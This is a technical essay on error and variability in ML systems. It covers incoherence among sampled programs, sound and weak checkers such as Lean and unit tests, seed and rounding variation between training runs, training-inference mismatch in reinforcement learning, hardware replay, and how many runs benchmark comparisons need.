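Disagreement between samples can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, and only one output is correct, at least one of the programs is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this into a measurement:

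- Error is the probability that a program the model writes for a task gives the wrong output on a random input.
- Incoherence is the probability that two programs the model writes independently for the task give different outputs on a random input.

Incoherence is at most twice the error. Two programs can disagree only if at least one is wrong, and the chance of that is at most the sum of their separate chances of being wrong. If two programs disagree on 20% of inputs, the error is at least 10%.

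The researchers tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. For each task, they sampled ten programs from a model and ran pairs of them on 1,000 generated inputs. Of the tasks where a model made some errors, its programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. Ranking the models by how often their programs disagreed gave almost the same order as ranking them by comparing their programs with known correct ones.

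More variation made errors easier to find. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten exposed 72% and 50 exposed 81%. With ten programs, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the share exposed from 54% to 81%. Perfectly repeatable greedy decoding would expose none, because it would produce the same program every time.

Agreement among a model's programs does not prove that they are correct. A model that always writes the same wrong program has an incoherence of zero and an error of 100%. On the MBPP tasks where the programs never disagreed, the average error was still 19%, compared with 30% across all tasks. On HumanEval it was 5%, compared with 11%. Agreement was therefore a good sign on these tasks, but incoherence gives only a lower limit on the error, with no upper limit.

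The lower limit also depends on each input having only one correct output. If the task is to find any shortest route, two correct programs may return different routes. A tester would then have to compare the routes' lengths to avoid counting correct programs as wrong.

### Generating and checking

Checking each answer can find a right answer that the model rarely gives. If the checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong answer, a program can keep sampling until the checker accepts an answer, as in a Las Vegas algorithm. If each try has a 1% chance of being right and the checker accepts every right answer, the program needs 100 tries on average and has a 95% chance of succeeding within 300. A majority vote would almost never find this answer if one wrong answer were more common.

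The generator's reliability affects only how many tries the program needs. If the generator never produces a right answer, the program never accepts an answer.

Mathematicians can use the proof checker Lean in this way. A Lean proof is a file that spells out every logical step, and a small program called the kernel (unrelated to GPU kernels) checks them all. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, notes that people need to trust only this kernel, so the proof itself can come from an untrusted source.

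In January 2026, AI systems solved problem 728 from a well-known list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument, and Harmonic's system Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. The mathematician Boris Alexeev then ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof and got a different one. This variation does no harm, because any proof that Lean's kernel accepts establishes the theorem.

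A sound checker can also catch mistakes that people miss. For another Erdős problem, ChatGPT wrote a proof that needed a function that never gives two inputs the same output, but the function it defined sometimes did. The mathematicians noticed this only after Aristotle had finished a Lean proof. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty function with one that worked, as they describe in *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026).

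### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. For instance, Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers, so the seemingly true statement "n − 1 is less than n" is false when n is 0. A similar mistake in formalizing a famous open problem could make the formal version easy to prove.

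The problem set in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how much work it takes to prepare formal statements. Of its 68 formal conjectures, 50 came from an existing library called Formal Conjectures. One of the researchers chose between versions where the library had several, and reviewed the other 18 conjectures, which software had translated into Lean. One problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. The set needed statements that a system could prove or disprove, so the researchers replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number.

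Even a correct formal statement may be narrower than people assume. OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows that a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The official prize problem has four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them solves it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI proved C and D, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and verify it. Unlike A and B, these statements allow an outside force to push the fluid, so a reader has to check the formal statement to see whether the proof relies on one.

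People also have to run the checker properly. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing step and processes the file with only a warning. The software that Hatfield (2026) used to test AI systems on open problems therefore treated warnings as errors and banned 19 words, including "sorry". Another member of the Lean community recommended a tool called Comparator. According to Lean's documentation, it confirms that the theorem matches a separately supplied statement, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through. Users can reduce this risk by adding a second kernel that must also accept the proof.

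Mathematicians may also want to understand why a theorem is true, which they can't learn from the kernel's check. Aaronson (2026) reported in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that in November 2026 experts were still writing clearer accounts of OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Most tasks have no sound checker. Programmers usually check code with tests, which a wrong program can pass. Suppose again that each try has a 1% chance of being right, and compare a sound checker with a weak one that accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. With either checker, the tries stop at the first accepted answer.

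| Maximum tries | Sound checker: right answer accepted | Sound checker: wrong answer accepted | Weak checker: right answer accepted | Weak checker: wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 8% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 0% | 17% | 83% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the limit behind the last two columns. If the generator is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, an accepted answer is right with probability

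pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

More tries make the checker more likely to accept an answer, but they can't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. In the example, an accepted answer has about a 17% chance of being correct. If the generator were right half the time, that chance would be about 95%, so the same tests can be adequate for easy tasks and almost useless for hard ones.

When a model retries each task until a checker accepts an answer, the share of accepted answers that are wrong across many tasks grows with the number of tries allowed. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to judge the accepted programs. The models solved the easy tasks in the first few tries, so later tries went mostly to hard tasks, where a wrong program was more likely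 to pass before a right one. When accepting a wrong program was counted as four times as bad as accepting a right one was good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models compared, even ignoring the computing needed for each try.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that, among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Some weaker models could not match a single try by GPT-4o, however many tries they had. Iyengar reports that the original tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This can be consistent with the higher error rate Stroebl and colleagues found for weaker models, because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs.

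Better tests can catch more wrong answers. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, has models repair real software and checks each repair with the developers' tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened these tests by covering more of the repaired code and writing plausible but wrong repairs that the new tests had to reject. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 repairs that had passed the old ones, or about 20%, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Some of the rejected repairs may have been right, because a stricter test can require details that the task never mentioned. Before the main experiment, the researchers found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them.

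Language models can also judge the answers, but judges can share mistakes just as generators do. Iyengar analysed 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements rather than one slightly raised the share of wrong answers accepted, from 50.7% to 53.4%, and hardly changed the final accuracy. On hard science questions, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. Iyengar therefore recommends testing the judges on a small set of questions with known answers before deciding how many judgements to pay for.

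## Variation between training runs

If a developer trains a model twice from the same recipe, the two versions will have different weights and will answer some questions differently.

### What varies, and what a seed fixes

After each batch of examples, the training program slightly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors, and it repeats this step many thousands of times. The table lists the main things that can differ between two runs.

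| Source | Effect | Does a seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Training starts from a different point | Yes |
| Data order | Each batch contains different examples | Yes |
| Data augmentation | Images get different random crops or flips | Yes |
| Dropout | Different parts of the network switch off at each step | Yes |
| Order of additions | Rounding errors differ | No |
| Type of GPU, software version | Rounding errors differ | No |

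A seed works only if every part of the program that draws random numbers uses it. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the shuffling, so three runs with different seeds all processed the data in the same order. The researchers therefore described the spread they measured as a lower limit.

Rounding varies more in training than in use because some kernels used in training add numbers in whatever order the GPU's cores finish. These kernels are used when the program works backwards through the network to find out how each weight contributed to an error. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility…* (2024) reports an experiment in which a small network was trained 1,000 times on one machine. Only the order of additions varied, yet each run produced a different set of weights. Deterministic kernels prevented this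 but increased training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

Training magnifies tiny differences. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The resulting networks differed about as much as networks trained with different seeds.

Fixing only some of the sources of randomness does little to reduce variation between runs. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues trained the neural network ResNet-50 to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. Two trained networks disagreed on an average of 14.89% of the test images when only the seed varied, and 14.68% when only the arithmetic varied.

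### The argument that the variation is harmless

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan (2023) argued that this variation is mostly an illusion caused by small test sets. Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories with 10,000 test images. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

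Jordan then split the test images into two halves to see whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, as they should if they were really better. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so someone who trains many networks and keeps the one with the best score gains almost nothing.

The networks' errors on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these events were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. If εᵢ is the share of networks that get image i wrong, independent errors on n images give the test score a variance of

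Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) / n²

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. The estimate for ImageNet was 0.034 points. A follow-up, *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), used 10,000 runs per setting and again found that the underlying variance was much smaller than the test-set variance.

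Jordan also found exceptions. Networks trained for too short a time differed in real quality, with an underlying standard deviation of 0.52 points. Copies of BERT-large, an older language model, also differed after further training on a small task, with an underlying standard deviation of 2.08 points. The smaller BERT-base varied much less, at 0.21 points.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Large language models are too expensive to train thousands of times, so the evidence comes from small models or a few runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was consistent within each size, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, which also had sudden jumps in error during training.

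The models agreed much less on individual questions. Their Cohen's kappa settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 means they always agree. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer about 62.5% of the time.

For larger models, how much scores vary between seeds depends on the test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly across eight seeds on most benchmarks, and still varied substantially when the data order was fixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a model benefits from first training on artificial strings of brackets. Three models with 3 billion parameters had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Training on brackets first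 raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points for every seed, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a study with one seed could have concluded either that the method harms grammar or that it helps.

Results can vary more when an existing model is trained further. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated such training with different seeds and tested every model on the same questions with greedy decoding. The variation between models was about twice the usual error bar, which accounts only for the choice of test questions. If errors on different questions were independent, as in Jordan's main experiment, the variation between models could not exceed that error bar. The models therefore probably differed in real quality, as the copies of BERT-large did.

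### Same accuracy, different decisions

Even when networks are equally accurate on average, the seed can determine how an individual case is classified. In Jordan's experiment, 36.2% of the networks classified one picture correctly, so the result for that picture was effectively random. Zhuang and colleagues' ImageNet networks all had an accuracy of about 76.6%, but any two of them gave different predictions for about 15% of the images.

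Suppose a bank trains two models, identical except for the random seed, to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and each is right 90% of the time. They could disagree about as many as 20% of the applicants, so the seed alone might determine whether an applicant is accepted. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that there may be no sense in which one of these models is more correct than the other. Averaging the predictions of many models makes the decision depend less on any one seed, but training and running them takes more computation.

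Zhuang and colleagues also warned that the variation is largest for small groups. Using photographs of celebrities, they measured how often networks failed to detect an attribute that was present. This miss rate varied 4.6 times as much between runs for men as for everyone together. However, only 1,387 of the 24,267 training photographs with the attribute showed men. If the test photographs had the same proportions, the smaller sample alone would make the men's rate vary about √(24,267 / 1,387), or 4.2, times as much. Most of the effect may therefore be the kind of noise that Jordan described.

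Networks can also differ in real quality on data unlike their training data. Jordan tested 1,000 ImageNet networks on sketches instead of photographs, and the underlying standard deviation in accuracy rose from 0.034 to 0.257 points. With that much variation, about one pair in every 50 networks would differ by more than one point.

A few runs may not reveal an occasional bad one. Coakley and Gundersen note in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) that most studies use three to ten seeds. If one run in 50 goes badly wrong, there is an 82% chance that none of ten runs will. They therefore used 100 seeds in each of 186 experiments. Models that forecast time series, such as electricity demand, produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image classifiers. Among image classifiers, average accuracy did not predict how much the runs varied.

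Behaviour that the main test doesn't measure can vary too. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) trained language models to follow instructions, using three random seeds, and tested them for human-like biases in judgement. The bias scores varied somewhat more between seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher one.

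Safety could also vary between training runs. If one run in 20 produced a model that was much easier to trick into giving dangerous instructions, testing models from three runs would miss the problem 86% of the time. Developers should therefore repeat their safety tests on the model they plan to release, even if an earlier model trained the same way passed.

### Reinforcement learning

In ordinary training, rounding usually just leads to a different network of similar quality, but in reinforcement learning it can ruin the network. When a language model is trained this way, it generates answers, a program gives each one a reward, and a trainer adjusts the model's weights to make answers with high rewards more probable.

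Developers usually run one program to generate a language model's answers and another to train the model on them. The generator produces one token at a time, while the trainer processes whole answers at once, so they add numbers in different orders. Even with identical weights, they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The trainer's formula assumes that the answers came from its own probabilities, which is only approximately true.

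Suppose two answers, A and B, both earn a reward of 1. The trainer gives each a probability of 50%, but the generator produces A 52% of the time. The simplest method raises an answer's probability each time it appears, so A becomes more probable although it is no better than B. Practical methods subtract the average reward, which removes the bias in this example but not in general.

The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each answer's effect by π/μ, where π is the trainer's probability for the answer and μ is the generator's. Here, A gets a weight of 0.50/0.52 and B gets 0.50/0.48, so their effects balance on average.

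Long answers make this harder, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the trainer's probability is 1% higher for each of 1,000 tokens, the weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. One such answer would outweigh all the others. Developers therefore cap the weights, discard answers with extreme weights, or weight each token separately. But *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a token's own ratio doesn't correct for the difference between the trainer's and generator's probabilities of producing the text before it.

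Thinking Machines Lab compared three ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Without correction for differences between the generator's and trainer's probabilities, the reward collapsed partway through, as the probabilities suddenly diverged. With importance weighting, training was stable and the probabilities stayed close, apart from occasional spikes in the difference. Training was also stable when the company used batch-invariant kernels and changed the trainer to match the generator bit for bit.

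### Using more precise numbers

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the simpler remedy of replacing BF16 with FP16, whose rounding steps are eight times finer. On long answers, the switch made the mismatch about 24 times smaller.

FP16 has fewer bits for very large and very small numbers, so small adjustments can round to zero. Trainers avoid this by multiplying the error by a large number before working backwards through the network, then dividing the results by the same number.

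To test the idea, Qi and colleagues chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a small reasoning model already solved 20% to 80% of the time. Since the model could solve every problem, a sound training method should raise its accuracy to nearly 100%. Where the table gives two figures, they come from different training programs.

| Method | Number format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
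| No correction | BF16 | 73%, 84% | Collapsed |
| Capped weight for each token | BF16 | 82%, 88% | Collapsed |
| Weight for whole answers, discarding extreme ones | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Plain importance weighting | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

Xin and colleagues later repeated the uncorrected BF16 experiment. The average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the model's score on a separate mathematics test fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. They then used Detent to make the trainer match the generator exactly. The reward reached 0.843 and training was still stable at step 600, though each token took 18% longer. This second run also used BF16, so stable training does not require high numerical precision if the two programs round in the same way.

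Thinking Machines Lab and Xin and colleagues each report only one run per method. Training runs vary so much that this would be weak evidence on its own, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also found that the mismatch between training and inference can by itself destabilise training in a wide range of set-ups. In that paper, carefully chosen corrections worked almost as well as exact agreement between the two.

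Higher precision has had more mixed results. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that changing the number format did not prevent collapse, and recommends adjusting the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. Exact agreement between the generator and trainer has become more practical. Earlier methods restricted how the two could divide their work among GPUs, but Unimatch, the system in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026), lets each keep its own arrangement.

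### When exact agreement is not enough

The generator and trainer can produce matching results while both use out-of-date weights. Trainers usually store the weights in 32 bits and round them to BF16 for the generator. BF16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If each training step raises a weight of that size by 0.000001, the rounded copy stays the same for about 60 steps and then jumps.

*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found that fewer than 1 in 200 of the rounded weights changed at each step, so the generator lagged 50 to 150 steps behind. The usual check does not detect this lag because it compares the generator with a trainer that uses the same rounded weights.

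The proposed remedy is to round at random. After ten steps, the weight in the example is about 8% of the way to the next BF16 value, so the program gives it about an 8% chance of being rounded up. Each rounded weight is then correct on average, and small changes have an effect straight away. The trainer also has to use exactly the same randomly rounded copy of the weights as the generator, because training often collapsed when it didn't.

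Random rounding did better by more than a point in 18 of 25 pairs of runs and worse in one, with an average gain of 6.1 points. It did not guarantee stability, since one of four runs on a set of logic puzzles still deteriorated near the end. Gao and Gao also describe a deterministic alternative that carries each rounding error over to the next step.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two other mismatches, neither caused by rounding. The generator may still be using older weights, or the trainer may split an answer's text into different tokens from those the generator produced. Developers can fix the second by sending the trainer the original tokens instead of the text.

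### Finding faulty hardware by replay

Exact repeatability is also useful in large training runs, where a faulty chip can occasionally return a wrong number without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. When thousands of chips train one model, they combine their results after every batch, so one chip's mistake can affect every copy of the weights.

If training is deterministic, engineers can look for such a chip as follows:

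1. Regularly save the weights, the position in the data and the state of every random number generator.
2. Load a saved state and repeat some steps on other chips of the same type.
3. Compare the results bit for bit.
4. If they differ, compare each original chip's share of the work with the repeated version to find where the difference began.

Google used deterministic replay to find faulty chips when it trained its first Gemini models. Without determinism, working chips would also give slightly different results each time they repeated a computation, which could hide a small hardware error.

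Replay has one-sided error, like the file checker. A mismatch proves that a chip failed or that the engineers overlooked a source of variation, but a match shows only that the repeated steps were probably correct. If a chip makes a mistake once in 10,000 steps, engineers would have to replay about 30,000 random steps to have a 95% chance of catching one. Replaying the steps where something looked wrong is more efficient.

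The original run must also be deterministic, so the slowdown applies to all of training. Zhuang and colleagues found that deterministic settings made ten common image networks take between 1.01 and 2.11 times as long. In the worst case, an older GPU running a network with large filters took 7.46 times as long. Another approach is to record the random choices during training, reuse them in the replay, and change the software to make the arithmetic repeatable. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) cites a study that used this approach to reproduce seven models exactly.

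Replay can also rule out a hardware fault. If a run has a sudden jump in error, like the two that van der Wal and colleagues found, engineers can repeat those steps on different chips. If the jump recurs bit for bit, they should look for the cause in the data, settings or software.

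## Measuring systems whose scores vary from run to run

If a new model scores 65% on a benchmark and the old one scored 63%, the difference may be due to chance. Either score would probably have been different with other questions, another run or another grader. Repeating the test measures only some of this uncertainty.

### Questions, answers and graders

Suppose half the questions in a large pool are easy and half are hard, and a model has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 30% chance for each hard one. Its true accuracy is 60%. A tester draws 100 questions at random and asks each one once. The score will vary because the share of easy questions changes from draw to draw, and because the model may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another.

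Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these effects with a standard identity. If A is the model's score on question x with random draws ε, then

Var(A) = Varₓ(E_ε[A]) + Eₓ(Var_ε[A])

The first term, the data variance, measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions. The second, the prediction variance, measures how much its result varies on the same question. In the example they are 0.09 and 0.15, which add up to 0.24. With 100 questions, the standard error of the score is √(0.24/100), or 4.9 percentage points. Averaging many runs on the same questions removes the prediction variance, but the data variance still gives a standard error of 3 points, which only more questions can reduce.

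A fixed seed makes every run give the same score, but any luck in the first run remains in that score. Greedy decoding doesn't help either. Suppose it makes the model always right on the easy questions and always wrong on the hard ones. The prediction variance is then zero, but the data variance rises to 0.25, so the standard error is 5 points. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At temperature 0.2 most of the noise came from the choice of questions, and at 0.8 most came from variation in the answers, but the total was about the same.

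Language-model judges add a third source of uncertainty. A judge may score the same answer differently the second time, and one judge may be consistently stricter than another. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores from different judges varied two to four times as much as repeated scores from one judge. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used a fixed panel of three judges and found that new answers from the tested models added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as regrading the old answers.

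The largest source of variance in a score depends on the benchmark. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three models judged 141 responses from a safety test. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and repeated runs for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80%. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences in strictness between judges dominated the uncertainty in the final score on two tests of conversation.

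| Source of variation | What reduces it | Effect of a fixed seed or temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | More questions, paired comparison | Does not remove it |
| The system's answers | More runs | Can hide it by repeating one answer |
| The grader's verdicts on the same answer | More gradings | Can hide it by repeating one verdict |
| Choice of grader | More graders | Does not remove it |
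| Wording of the prompt | Several wordings | Does not remove it |

Adding more questions can't correct for a strict judge, because the judge is strict on all of them. Messing showed this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The target was the average verdict of three judges using five prompt wordings. With one judge and one wording, the usual 95% interval contained this average only 78% of the time after 2,000 matches. After 100 matches, the interval was wider and contained the average more often.

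Published error bars often reflect only the variation between repeated runs. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, used error bars of this kind, and they separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, the error bars separated none of the pairs. Error bars from reruns alone are enough only if people care about performance on those exact tasks, as with the published questions of a driving test.

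### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents vary on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with extra training as a coding agent), and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the programs that pass a model its task and carry out its commands. One was the researchers' own simple nano-agent, and the other was R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE-preview had been trained. They ran each combination on all 500 tasks ten times at the model's usual temperature and ten times at zero, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

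The table gives the average share of tasks solved and the standard deviation across the ten runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
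| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation, because of rounding, batching and the other causes covered earlier. In several rows the standard deviation rose, but this may be chance, because with ten runs a measured standard deviation of 1.2 is consistent with a true value from about 0.8 to 2.2.

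At temperature zero, DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% on nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% on R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's hardly changed. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that DeepSWE-preview benefits from random exploration, though they didn't test other explanations, such as greedy decoding making the model repeat itself. Whatever the cause, a tester who chose temperature zero to get a steadier score would have badly underestimated how well the agent performs in actual use. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, therefore advises testers to lower the temperature only if users will run the system that way too.

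Small differences early in a run can decide whether it succeeds. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent typically diverged at the fifth token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. One then wrote a plan to search for a particular class, searched only one file and later inserted its code in the wrong place. The other wrote a plan to check the source code more generally, searched the whole directory and solved the task.

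These standard deviations describe reruns on the same 500 tasks, so they understate the uncertainty about new tasks. DeepSWE-preview's score of 34.4% implies a total variance of 0.226 per task (0.344 × 0.656). With 500 new tasks, the standard error of a single run would be about 2.1 points instead of 1.5.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents are equally good and each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If a tester runs each once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so one agent will lead by two points or more about 35% of the time.

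Averaging n runs of each agent reduces the standard deviation of the difference to σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of one run. To detect a true difference Δ reliably, the tester needs

n ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 if the tester accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference between equal agents, and z₂ is 0.84 if the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The formula then simplifies to about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)². For σ = 1.5, detecting a difference of two points takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting one point takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations from 0.7 to 1.8 points, so detecting a one-point difference would take between 8 and 51 runs of each agent. These run counts apply only to detecting differences on those 500 tasks.

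In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) applied the same reasoning to a single task. Agents edited a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and the researchers scored the edited program on a million flights that the agents had not seen. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above one that left on time. The original program scored 0.7148.

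The researchers combined three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. When the researchers compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the worse agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that telling two agents apart would take about 39 runs of each with one model and 113 with the other. A larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, which about 21 runs of each model could detect, but the smaller model still scored higher in 28% of single-run comparisons. These gaps come from one task, and the researchers picked the widest ones after seeing the results, so a comparison planned in advance might need more runs.

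Some methods add another source of variation because each run produces a different system. For example, a program can improve an agent by repeatedly rewriting its instructions and keeping the versions that score best. Zeng, Lan and colleagues measured this variation in 1,030 runs of such methods in *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026). They replaced σ² in the formula with τ² + σ², where τ is the standard deviation in true quality between the agents that different runs produce.

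Testing one finished agent many times reduces only σ. If σ and τ are both 3 points, detecting a difference of 3.4 points between two methods takes 25 runs of each. Even with perfectly accurate tests, it would take 13.

In nine papers on such methods, the new method typically led its closest rival by 3.4 points. Zeng and colleagues calculate that confirming a lead of this size takes about 5 runs of each method on SpreadsheetBench, 10 on OfficeQA, 19 on ALFWorld and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Only 6 of the 171 published results they examined averaged more than one run. On Terminal-Bench, running each of four methods once would identify the best one only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

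### Comparing systems question by question

Testers can often detect smaller differences by giving both systems the same questions and comparing the results one question at a time. Suppose two systems answer 500 questions with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 240 | 30 |
| A wrong | 12 | 218 |

A scores 54% and B scores 50.4% on the same 500 questions, a difference of 3.6 points. Because both systems answered the same easy and hard questions, the paired standard error of the difference is only 1.3 points, which makes the lead convincing. If they had answered separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error would be about 3.2 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

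The gain comes from the covariance in the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The more the systems succeed and fail on the same questions, the larger the covariance and the smaller the variance of the difference.

McNemar's test uses only the 42 questions on which the systems disagree. If the systems were equally good, each would win about half of these. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would happen less than 1% of the time.

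Pairing works even better when testers also average several answers to each question. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 questions. For two models that are each right about half the time, comparing their separate scores can establish only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers this minimum to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Two systems being compared must receive exactly the same questions, including the same version of any software the questions involve. Jarmak rejected one of her planned comparisons because one system would have received the original software and the other a modified copy.

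Pairing also doesn't replace repeated runs. In another of Jarmak's tests, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a lead of 0.300 on one task. After three runs of each, the overall lead was 0.0035, too small to distinguish from zero, and the lead on that task had disappeared.

### The best of ten runs

If a developer runs a system ten times and reports the highest score, that score will usually be too high. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected excess is the standard deviation multiplied by a number that depends only on the number of runs.

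| Runs | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Excess if the standard deviation is 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |

Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.6, but its best run scored 26.4%. If a developer compares the best of ten runs of their own system with a single run of an equally good rival, the developer's system will score higher ten times out of eleven.

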